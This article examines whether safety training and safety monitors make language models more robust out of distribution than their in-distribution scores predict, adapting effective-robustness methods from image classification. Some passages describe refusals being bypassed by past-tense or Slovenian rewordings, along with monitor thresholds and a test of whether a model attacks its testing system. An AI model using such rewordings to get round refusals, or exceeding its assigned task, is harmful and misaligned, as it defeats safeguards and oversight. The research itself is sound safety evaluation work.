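# Does safety training make AI models more robust than their in-distribution scores predict?

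## Safety training and the two kinds of test

Developers use safety training to teach an AI language model to avoid harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, it can answer almost any request, including harmful ones. Most safety training is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

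Developers test safety training by giving the model prompts and counting its harmful answers. A test is in-distribution (ID) when its prompts come from the same source as the safety training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a source the training did not cover, such as another language or a new trick for getting around refusals. Safety training usually improves ID scores and often improves OOD scores too. It is much less clear whether OOD scores improve by more than ID scores would predict.

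### A model that refuses plain requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 5,000 illegal requests paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The model then gave harmful answers to 3.5% of new illegal requests in plain words, such as "how to build a bomb", and to 50% of requests in the past tense, which ask how people used to do such things. To a human reader, the change of tense doesn't change what the person wants.

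A change of language can have a similar effect. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusals had already been removed and trained it to refuse again with 2,889 English examples. Afterwards it answered fewer than 0.1% of the harmful English test prompts but 19.8% of the Slovenian ones. The Slovenian prompts cover the same categories of crime, but the team generated them separately, so they are not literal translations. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a model may also give a harmful answer to a literal translation of a request it refuses, especially in a language with little training data.

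### OOD relative to what?

A distribution is a source of examples together with how often each kind of example appears in it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a study of image classifiers, uses D for the distribution that supplied the training data and D′ for a different one. The in-distribution (ID) score measures performance on examples from D that the researchers held back from training, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures performance on examples from D′. A good ID score guarantees good performance only on further examples from D, and performance on D′ could be very different.

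So a prompt is OOD only with respect to a particular training set, and one has to say which. Safety papers use the label inconsistently. Wang and colleagues took the illegal requests in their training set from the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and their plain test requests from two other collections, but they call the plain test ID. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained on a cleaned mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and one other dataset, tested on harmful requests from three outside collections, and call that test OOD.

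Kumar and colleagues checked whether their outside prompts were out of distribution (OOD) by training a classifier to tell them from the training prompts. Its AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998. (AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen outside prompt as more likely to come from outside than a randomly chosen training prompt; 0.5 is guesswork.) The same method gave 0.503 on two samples of the training data. The topics also differed, since categories of harm that made up 14% of the training prompts made up 39% of the test prompts. The plain requests in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment were therefore probably slightly OOD too, with the 3.5% result reflecting a small shift and the 50% past-tense result a larger one.

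The choice of in-distribution test can change how robust a model appears. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of image models trained on different datasets. When the in-distribution test came from either group's training dataset, the other group looked more robust.

Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which tests are unfamiliar to a model. A model that read plenty of Slovenian in pretraining has met the language before, even if its safety training was all in English. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that when a pretrained model does worse on a test, the drop may reflect the distance between the test and everything the model has learned from, including its pretraining data. Safety researchers usually count only the training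 that comes after pretraining. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) defend this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, arguing that models pick up most of their safety behaviour after pretraining. That seems reasonable only as a working assumption, since knowledge from pretraining can still help a model on a test unlike its safety training.

(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "It remains a working assumption, since knowledge from pretraining can still help a model on an unfamiliar test.")

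Companies train their models and monitors on huge safety datasets, so an outsider can seldom tell what is new to these systems. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a dataset that deliberately left out certain kinds of failure, then testing them on those kinds.

### Three interventions

Refusal training uses harmful requests paired with refusals to train a model to decline such requests. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate the refusals. In another common version, direct preference optimization, each request comes with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

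Adversarial training teaches a model to behave as its developers want under attacks designed to make it fail. These attacks may be hostile prompts, often written by a second model that searches for weaknesses, or direct changes to the model's internal states. The trained model resists attacks of these kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a current example, in which an automated attacker helps train the model to ignore malicious instructions in web pages and other outside content.

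Monitor fine-tuning uses conversations labeled "safe" or "unsafe" to train a separate classifier, without changing the model itself. The classifier gives each new conversation a probability of being unsafe, and the developer can block or review those that score above a threshold.

### The scores

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that, according to a human or automated judge, produced the unwanted behaviour. The safe rate is one minus the attack success rate, so the Llama-3.1-8B model had a safe rate of 96.5% on plain requests and 50% on past-tense ones.

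These figures are hard to compare between papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many comparisons of attack success rates to comparing one treatment's three-year survival rate with another's two-year rate. Papers differ in their judges, their attacks and the number of tries an attacker gets, and an attack that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. For the question here, every model must take the same ID test and the same OOD test under the same rules, though the two tests may differ in difficulty.

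Monitors need another measure, because a monitor that flags everything catches every unsafe conversation. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate, the share of safe conversations that the monitor wrongly flags. The monitor scores each conversation and flags those above a threshold. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of safe ID conversations score above it, about 22 of the 2,160 in their test set. Recall is then the share of unsafe conversations that score above the same threshold. The false positive rate is fixed at 1% only for ID conversations, and the monitor may wrongly flag a much larger share of safe conversations in, say, a language it never trained on.

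The matching problem for the model itself is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Test sets such as XSTest measure it with innocent prompts that look dangerous. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on any set of harmful prompts, ID or OOD, so a safe rate means little without this check. Developers therefore tend to report both rates. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

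### Along the usual relation or above it

English-only training cut the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of harmful answers in Slovenian from 73.3% to 19.8%. This is a large out-of-distribution improvement, though 19.8% is still a poor result. We can't tell from these figures whether the training made the model more robust than its English score predicts, because that score also rose steeply, and we might expect a model that gets better at refusing in English to get better in Slovenian too.

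Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran into the same problem with image models. Models that scored higher on the standard test also tended to score higher on unfamiliar images, regularly enough that one score could be predicted from the other. Many apparent gains in robustness were no larger than the models' better standard scores would predict. They therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's OOD score lies above the score predicted from its standard score.

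In an invented example, ordinary models with an ID safe rate of 80% score about 50% on an OOD test, and those with an ID safe rate of 95% score about 70%. A developer trains a model and raises its ID safe rate from 80% to 95% and its OOD score from 50% to 70%. The 20-point OOD gain is what the higher ID score predicts, so the model has gained no effective robustness. If its OOD score had risen to 85%, 15 points of the gain would be effective robustness. If it had risen only to 60%, the model would be safer than before but still below what its ID score predicts.

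The question is whether a model or monitor that has had one of the three interventions scores higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests than ordinary ones with the same in-distribution (ID) score. Answering it requires a usual relation between ID and OOD safety scores, and we can't assume one exists from image classification results without checking.

The answer matters most to people who must predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. For example, a company may be about to offer its model in a language that has no safety test. If its training method only moves models along the usual relation, the ID score and the record of similar shifts give the best available forecast, and another method with the same ID score would work as well. If the method raises models above the relation, a forecast from the ID score alone is too pessimistic, and the company has a reason to prefer that method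 over another with the same ID score.

More testing helps, but it cannot remove the need for such forecasts. Feng and colleagues point out that developers are likely to train the next generation of models against any failures a new benchmark exposes, and the benchmark then stops being OOD. Good results on an unfamiliar test are also limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. After an earlier security incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether GPT-6 Astra would attack parts of the testing system outside its assigned task. The model made no such attacks, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that it would respect every limit on its authority in real use. The same caution applies to effective robustness. If a model does better than expected on past-tense requests, that is some evidence of how it will handle other rewordings, but weaker evidence of how it will handle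 requests in Slovenian.

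## How effective robustness is calculated

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical image classifiers to show why ranking models by out-of-distribution (OOD) score alone can mislead. The first labels 80% of standard test images and 75% of unfamiliar ones correctly, and the second labels 90% and 76% correctly. The second scores one point higher on the unfamiliar images, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, while the first classifier's drops only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first classifier more robust, even though its OOD score is lower.

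Ordinary models with an in-distribution (ID) score of 80% may drop more or less than those at 90%, so comparing drops alone is not enough. A 5-point drop is impressive only if a typical model with the same ID score drops further. Effective robustness therefore compares each model's out-of-distribution (OOD) score with a baseline, the OOD score that an ordinary model with the same ID score would get.

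### Fitting the baseline

The calculation starts with comparison models that have not had the intervention. Taori and colleagues used 78 image classifiers, ranging from AlexNet, which labels 57% of the standard test images correctly, to versions of EfficientNet that score above 80%. All 78 were trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and none had a feature intended to make it robust. The team excluded 86 models with such features, and 30 trained on much more data, from the baseline fit. Including them would have pulled the baseline towards those models and hidden part of any robustness they had gained.

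The comparison models need ID scores that range from below to above that of the model under study. They can include versions of the same model. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) used 78 separate classifiers for one baseline. For another, they saved computing time by training a single model and testing it at successive stages of its training, and these scores also fell on a straight line. Choosing comparison models is harder for safety researchers because almost every released chat model has had some safety training.

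The next step is to score every model on both tests. For a model f, acc₁(f) is the ID score and acc₂(f) is the OOD score. Where an OOD test covered only some of ImageNet's categories, Taori and colleagues limited the ID test to the same ones. A safety comparison should similarly match the mix of topics in the two tests. A model may handle questions about weapons better than questions about fraud, so a difference in topics could be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

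The researchers then transform both scores, fit a straight line through the comparison models, and convert the line's predictions back into ordinary scores. Shi and colleagues write the resulting baseline as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here x is the ID score, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit is the reverse operation, which turns any number back into a score between 0 and 1. The fit supplies the slope w and the intercept b. The effective robustness of f is

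ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model exactly on the line has a ρ of zero. Expit converts the prediction back from the logit scale, so ρ is in percentage points.

A given ρ is more informative when the comparison models follow the line closely. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the transformed OOD scores that the line accounts for. Taori and colleagues got an R² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test, but only 0.83 for one set of video frames. When the fit is loose, ordinary models also fall some distance from the line, so a small ρ is weak evidence that a model differs from them. To estimate the line's uncertainty, Taori and colleagues refitted it 1,000 times, each time on a random draw from the comparison models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied only shifts with a strong linear trend, and Shi and colleagues suggest setting a minimum quality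 of fit before using effective robustness.

A single straight line can also be a poor fit for the baseline. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the baseline separately below and above ResNet-50's score. OpenAI similarly built some of its tests for GPT-5.6 around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so a baseline fitted to those models and their successors might bend too.

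### Logit and probit axes

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A model with a safe rate of 80% gives four safe answers for every harmful one, so its logit is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. At 98% the odds are 49 to 1 and the logit is 3.89. At 50% the logit is 0. Miller and colleagues mostly use the probit instead, which converts a score to a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 98% becomes 2.05. Both scales are unbounded, whereas a sloping line on raw percentages must eventually run past 0% or 100%. Miller and colleagues found their trends substantially more precise on either transformed scale than on the raw one.

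An invented baseline shows what can go wrong without the transformation:

logit(OOD) = 0.8 × logit(ID) − 1.0

Under this rule, ordinary models with ID safe rates of 80%, 90% and 98% have OOD safe rates of 52.7%, 68.1% and 89.2%. Plotted as raw percentages, these points lie on a curve. A researcher who drew a straight line through the first two points would expect an OOD safe rate of 80.4% at an ID safe rate of 98%, and would credit an ordinary model there with about 9 points of effective robustness. The same line predicts a negative OOD safe rate for any model with an ID safe rate below about 46%.

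The transformed scales also give more weight to gains near 100%. Cutting a failure rate from 4% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the logit, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%, a change half as large in percentage points. The probit stretches the ends of the scale less than the logit does. A logit baseline and a probit baseline that agree in the middle of the range can therefore differ near 100%, so a careful study of high-scoring models would try both.

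### An invented safety example

A hypothetical model on the invented baseline has an ID safe rate of 80% and an OOD safe rate of 52.7%. Its developer tries two hypothetical interventions. Intervention A raises the ID rate to 98% and the OOD rate to 89.2%. Intervention B raises the ID rate to 90% and the OOD rate to 80%.

To find the effective robustness of B, the developer takes the logit of 0.90, which is 2.20. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 1.0 gives 0.76, which expit converts to an expected OOD score of 68.1%. B's actual OOD score is 80%, so ρ is about 12 points. The same steps for A give an expected score of 89.2%, which matches its actual score, so ρ is zero.

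Taori and colleagues pair ρ with a simpler measure, relative robustness, which compares the model after an intervention, f′, with the same model before it, f:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

| Model | ID score | OOD score | Expected OOD score | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before intervention | 80% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 0 | |
| After A | 98% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0 | +36.5 |
| After B | 90% | 80.0% | 68.1% | +11.9 | +27.3 |

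A would be the better model to release, since it is safer on both tests, but its OOD score is no higher than its ID score predicts. B's OOD score is higher than predicted, so its training may be worth combining with A's. If the combined model had an ID score of 98% and stayed as far above the line on the logit scale as B is now, its OOD score would be about 94%, though the two may not combine this well.

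Taori and colleagues hold that a useful robustness intervention needs both a positive ρ and a positive τ. The example of A shows why a positive τ isn't enough. A positive ρ isn't enough either, because an intervention can lower a model's ID score so much that even a poor OOD score is above the baseline's prediction. If an intervention took the original model down to 60% on the ID test and 45% on the OOD test, the baseline would predict an OOD score of only 33.7%. ρ would be about +11 points, even though the model had become less safe on both tests. This happens in practice. On one test of video frames, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version.

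For safety scores, ρ and τ can both be positive and still be meaningless. Suppose a model refuses nine in ten prompts at random, regardless of what they ask, and answers the rest harmfully. It would score about 90% on any set of harmful prompts, familiar or not. Against the invented baseline, its ρ would be +22 points and its τ +37, both better than B's, but it would also refuse nine in ten harmless requests. Measuring effective robustness therefore also requires the over-refusal check, preferably on both familiar and unfamiliar harmless prompts.

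Some researchers use a simpler measure, the OOD score divided by the ID score. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports both this ratio and effective robustness for a group of image models, and reaches similar conclusions from each. But the two measures can disagree. In the invented example, the ratio rises from 66% to 91% under A and to 89% under B, so A looks better by this measure. Most of that rise comes from moving up the line, where the gap between ID and OOD scores narrows for ordinary models too.

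Even ρ is hard to compare between models with very different ID scores. B's advantage on the logit scale corresponds to 12 points at an ID score of 90% but only about 5 points at 98%, because an ordinary model with that ID score already has an OOD score of 89.2%, which leaves little room for improvement.

### Scores near 100%

Developers often report safety scores very close to the maximum. For example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which is about one violation per 2,100 outputs. On the many safety tests with only a few hundred prompts, a handful of answers determines a model's position on the transformed axis.

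The table below shows this for an ID test of 250 prompts. The last column applies the invented baseline to the score and, in brackets, to both ends of its 95% confidence interval.

| Harmful answers | Safe rate | 95% interval | Logit | Expected OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.0% | 74.6–84.5% | 1.39 | 53% (47–59%) |
| 25 | 90.0% | 85.7–93.1% | 2.20 | 68% (61–75%) |
| 5 | 98.0% | 95.4–99.1% | 3.89 | 89% (81–94%) |
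| 1 | 99.6% | 97.8–99.9% | 5.52 | 97% (88–99%) |
| 0 | 100% | 98.5–100% | infinite | 100% (91–100%) |

One additional harmful answer lowers the logit by 0.70 when the model already has one, about 28 times as much as when it has 50. When failures are this rare, a single prompt, perhaps one that the judge misread, can shift the expected OOD score by more than 2 points. A model with no failures has no finite logit and can't be included in the fit without some adjustment.

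The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a method for proportions that works better on small tests than the usual formula. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 times the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the score and N is the number of prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this error shrinks to zero as the score approaches 100%, so the interval for a perfect score has no width and wrongly suggests certainty. With one failure in 250, the interval runs past 100%. The problem also affects less extreme scores. In their simulations with 100 questions and true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

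Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by assuming that every true score is equally likely and updates that assumption using the results. The Bayesian method can also handle perfect scores. After 250 safe answers out of 250, the mean of the updated distribution is 99.6%, which has a finite logit, unlike 100%. Arawjo (2026) also warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that evaluations with fewer than 100 items should not use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results.

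The uncertainty in ρ should include the error from both tests. Suppose A and B were each tested on 250 ID prompts and 250 OOD prompts. If we treat the baseline as known exactly, combining the Wilson intervals gives a range for ρ of about −7 to +9 points for A and +3 to +21 for B. B is probably above the baseline, but possibly by only a little. A's estimate of zero is compatible with a moderate gain or loss. Uncertainty about the baseline would widen both ranges.

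Random error in the ID scores also tends to flatten the fitted line, because ordinary least squares treats those scores as exact. The baseline is then too low for models with high ID scores, so these models, which usually have the most safety training, appear more robust than they are. Larger ID tests reduce this bias.

These intervals don't account for the judge's mistakes. If an automated judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model with a true safe rate of 99.6% will appear to have one of about 98.6%, which lowers its expected OOD score on the invented baseline by about 5 points. If the judge made no such mistakes on the OOD test, the model's effective robustness would appear about 5 points higher than it is. Arawjo advises researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. The recommended remedy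 is to have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the full set of scores. Few papers do this, and Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

Developers can also keep scores away from the maximum by making the test harder. OpenAI introduced more difficult safety tests because its models had come close to the maximum on the older ones. But measuring effective robustness still requires ID prompts from the same source as the training data. Prompts that are harder because they use unfamiliar tricks would turn the ID test into another OOD test.

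### Models with different training data

So far every model has had the same ID test, which is fair only if they were all trained on data from the same source. For example, two companies, P and Q, might each train a model to refuse harmful requests, using their own collections of examples. Each model might have a safe rate of 95% on a test drawn from its own company's collection, 80% on the other company's test, and 75% on an OOD test that is new to both.

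If P's test is the ID test, the invented baseline predicts an OOD score of 79.5% for P's model and 52.7% for Q's. P's model seems to fall 4.5 points short of its prediction, and Q's seems to beat its prediction by 22 points. Using Q's test instead reverses the results. Both models have the same OOD score, and each looks robust only when the ID test is partly unfamiliar to it, because its low ID score lowers the prediction.

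Shi and colleagues found this pattern in image models and proposed using an ID test for each training source. With two sources the baseline becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are the model's scores on the two ID tests. On transformed axes the baseline is now a flat plane instead of a line, and ρ is still the real OOD score minus the predicted one. If the fit gives both tests equal weight, the models from P and Q have the same expected score and therefore the same effective robustness.

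Fitting the plane requires models whose two ID scores vary separately. Shi and colleagues got them by training some models on one dataset, some on the other, and some on mixtures in different proportions. One of their comparisons used 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a collection of captioned images from the web), or on both. With ImageNet as the only ID test, the baseline was poor at predicting scores on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects (R² = 0.216). Adding a LAION test raised R² to 0.982. It also reduced the apparent effective robustness of the models trained only on LAION, averaged over four OOD tests, from 5.96 points to 0.00.

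Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge this result but keep ImageNet as their only ID test. They study CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and argue that most of these are clearly more robust than conventional classifiers when ImageNet is the ID test. The two positions are compatible. If we know only the models' ImageNet scores, we should expect a CLIP model to do better on unfamiliar images than a conventional classifier with the same score. But the second ID test suggests that most of this gap comes from the difference in data rather than the training method. A study of safety training needs to separate these two effects whenever it compares interventions that use different examples.

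The version with several ID tests requires sources that resemble one another more than they resemble the OOD test, and each additional source requires more models to fit the baseline. Shi and colleagues compared only two datasets at a time. Their method also requires full knowledge of each model's training data, so it doesn't apply directly to models whose data is private.

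## Why scores on familiar and unfamiliar data rise together

The baseline for effective robustness works only if ordinary models with the same ID score have similar OOD scores. Older theory gave little reason to expect this. It bounds the gap between a model's ID and OOD accuracy based on how much the two distributions differ, but within that bound, models with equal ID scores can have very different OOD scores. Researchers found a much tighter relation in experiments on a different question.

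### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test sets for almost a decade. Many suspected that the classifiers had become good at those particular images rather than at recognising objects in general. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They took new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

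On new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The newest classifiers lost the least, although they should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the drop. The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 classifier went from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method went from 85.6% to 73.1%. Plotted as raw percentages, the scores lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new one.

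Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably just slightly harder. To see how much image selection mattered, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how readily human labellers had matched each image to its category. All the images had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between versions. Each version still gave a good linear fit.

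They also sketched how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the reverse of the probit. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, a classifier's accuracy on that test is

Φ((skill − m) / √(v + 1))

The probit of this accuracy is (skill − m) / √(v + 1), which increases linearly with skill. The same holds for a second test with its own m and v, so plotting models' probits on one test against their probits on the other gives a straight line. A higher average difficulty on the OOD test lowers the line, and a wider spread of difficulties on that test flattens it.

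Recht and colleagues warn that this is an illustration and may not be the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier. The equivalent assumption for safety would be that a prompt that is hard for one model to handle safely is also among the harder prompts for other models. That could easily be false for two models trained on different kinds of attack.

### Different models on the same line

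Miller and colleagues then tested how widely the pattern holds, using more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of shift. The table gives the fit on probit axes for some of these shifts.

| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
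| Wildlife photos, with ImageNet pretraining | Photos from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, without pretraining | Photos from cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On several of these shifts, old and simple methods fell on the same line as modern neural networks. One of the older methods, nearest neighbours, labels an image by finding the most similar training images.

The team also varied one thing at a time on CIFAR-10. They changed model size and other training settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the data. Each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99 each time. They got the same result on four other distribution shifts.

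Collecting more examples from the same source adds no effective robustness on shifts like these. If safety scores behave the same way, more refusal examples of the same kind wouldn't add any either.

Later work has found the correlation again. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually changing disturbances, larger models lost less accuracy, but size no longer helped once the analysis controlled for ID accuracy. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the link between ID and OOD scores as so common that its effect must be removed before two OOD tests can be compared. Otherwise the tests would seem to agree simply because better models do better on both.

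### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues describe a simple mathematical setting in which the linear relationship can be proved. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the task is to give it one of two equally common labels, y = +1 or y = −1. Inputs with label y are scattered around the point y·μ in a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The distance of μ from zero is the signal, and σ is the noise.

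The OOD distribution has the same form with a new centre and a new amount of noise:

μ′ = α·μ + s·Δ and σ′ = γ·σ

The number α scales the signal, and γ scales the noise. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and s sets how far the centre moves in that direction. Each classifier is linear, with a list of weights θ. It multiplies every number in the input by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The key assumption is that θ depends only on the training data, so it carries no information about Δ.

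The proof starts from the ID accuracy. For a given label, the weighted total follows a bell curve, with mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is right when the total has the same sign as y, so

probit(ID accuracy) = (θ·μ) / (σ‖θ‖)

This is the signal that the classifier picks up, divided by the noise. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · probit(ID accuracy) + (s / γσ) · cos(θ, Δ)

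The slope is α/γ because the shift multiplies every classifier's signal by α and its noise by γ, and so multiplies its signal-to-noise ratio by α/γ. Only the last term differs between classifiers with the same ID accuracy, and it depends on the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. The cosine is 1 when θ and Δ point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. The cosine is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.003 for 100,000. Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

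|probit(OOD) − (α/γ) · probit(ID)| ≤ (s / γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

In their simulation, Miller and colleagues set α = 0.7, γ = 1, s = 0.5 and d = 100,000. Suppose σ is 1. A classifier with an ID accuracy of 97.7% has a probit of 2, so the line predicts an OOD probit of 1.4, or 91.9% accuracy. With 95% probability, the true OOD accuracy is within 0.1 points of that. With only 100 dimensions, that range would widen to between about 90% and 94%.

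The theorem covers only linear classifiers on artificial data. In the simulation, nearest neighbours and another nonlinear method followed the same line, which the proof doesn't explain. The theorem is mainly useful for showing which assumptions the line depends on, because Miller and colleagues could drop them one at a time.

### Three ways to break the theorem

**A shift chosen by someone who knows the model.** An attacker who knows θ can point Δ in the opposite direction, which makes the cosine between them −1 in any number of dimensions. In the example above, the OOD probit falls from 1.4 to 0.9 and accuracy from 91.9% to 81.6%. The same shift would barely affect another classifier with the same ID accuracy but weights in a very different direction, so the ID score no longer predicts the OOD score.

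If the attacker instead fits a separate shift to each linear classifier, they all lose the same 0.5 and fall on a lower line. The loss varies more among real networks. Ordinary image classifiers have little or no resistance to changes made specifically to fool them, even when their ID accuracy is high, while several special training methods give substantial resistance. Miller and colleagues therefore say that such attacks do not follow a linear trend.

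If a model's pretraining data reveals something about the shift Δ, the model's weights are no longer independent of Δ, and it can score above the line. This may explain the wildlife photos, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained from scratch. ImageNet includes photos of objects from many angles, and Miller and colleagues suggest that this helps with cameras in new places. On satellite images, which are all taken from above, models with the same pretraining stayed on the usual line.

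**Change in covariance**

Covariance describes how much the inputs vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The theorem assumes equal noise in every direction, but real data varies far more in some directions than in others. Adding equal noise to every direction of such data hurts some classifiers much more than others.

Suppose classifier A relies on a feature with a signal of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and classifier B relies on one with a signal of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Both have a probit of 2, so both are right 97.7% of the time. Now add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features. A's accuracy falls to 58%, because the noise is five times as large as its signal, while B's falls only to 92%. If the added noise were instead proportional to each feature's standard deviation, at 0.1 for A and 1 for B, both would fall to 92% and stay on a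 common line.

Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. The linear fit was poor when the noise was equal in every direction, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. They also found that in the Gaussian setting with unequal noise, a standard technique that penalises large weights improves robustness. A plausible reason is that a classifier needs large weights to use small features like A's. So when the linear trend breaks down, a change to training can improve robustness beyond what the line would predict.

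Covariance also matters for other predictors of OOD performance. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) studies linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal states. Their OOD performance rises almost linearly with a measure of similarity between probes (R² = 0.98), but using the wrong covariance in that measure lowers R² to 0.83.

### When the line disappears or slopes down

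The clearest exception to this pattern in the experiments of Miller and colleagues is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients. Models have to detect whether an image contains tumour tissue. The OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

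Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread in OOD scores, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slide and resemble one another, so the test contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. When the team imitated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the test images with many altered copies of a few originals, the OOD scores became much more variable. Safety tests that fill a few templates with different topics could have the same problem.

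*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on the same tissue images. The team took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their earlier training, and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. This pattern disappeared when the team compared the ten networks using only the results after ten passes, where ID scores were similar and OOD scores varied widely. Earlier studies that compared only finished models could have missed the pattern in the same way.

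The ordinary models covered a narrow range of ID scores, so their downward slope was faint. It became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added thousands of classifiers that they had trained to rely on different features. But they also found inverse correlations to some degree on four of five further datasets, using standard training methods. One of these is a text dataset of scientific abstracts, with ID and OOD tests from different periods. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are.

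Teney and colleagues argue that a model can score higher on ID data and lower on OOD data when it learns spurious features, which help predict the label in the training data but mislead elsewhere. In one dataset, most waterbirds in the training photos appear against one type of background, and the test reverses the association. Learning to use the background therefore raises a model's ID score and lowers its OOD score. Teney and colleagues also prove, in a simple linear setting, that adding one spurious feature to a model can lower its error on ID data while raising it on OOD data.

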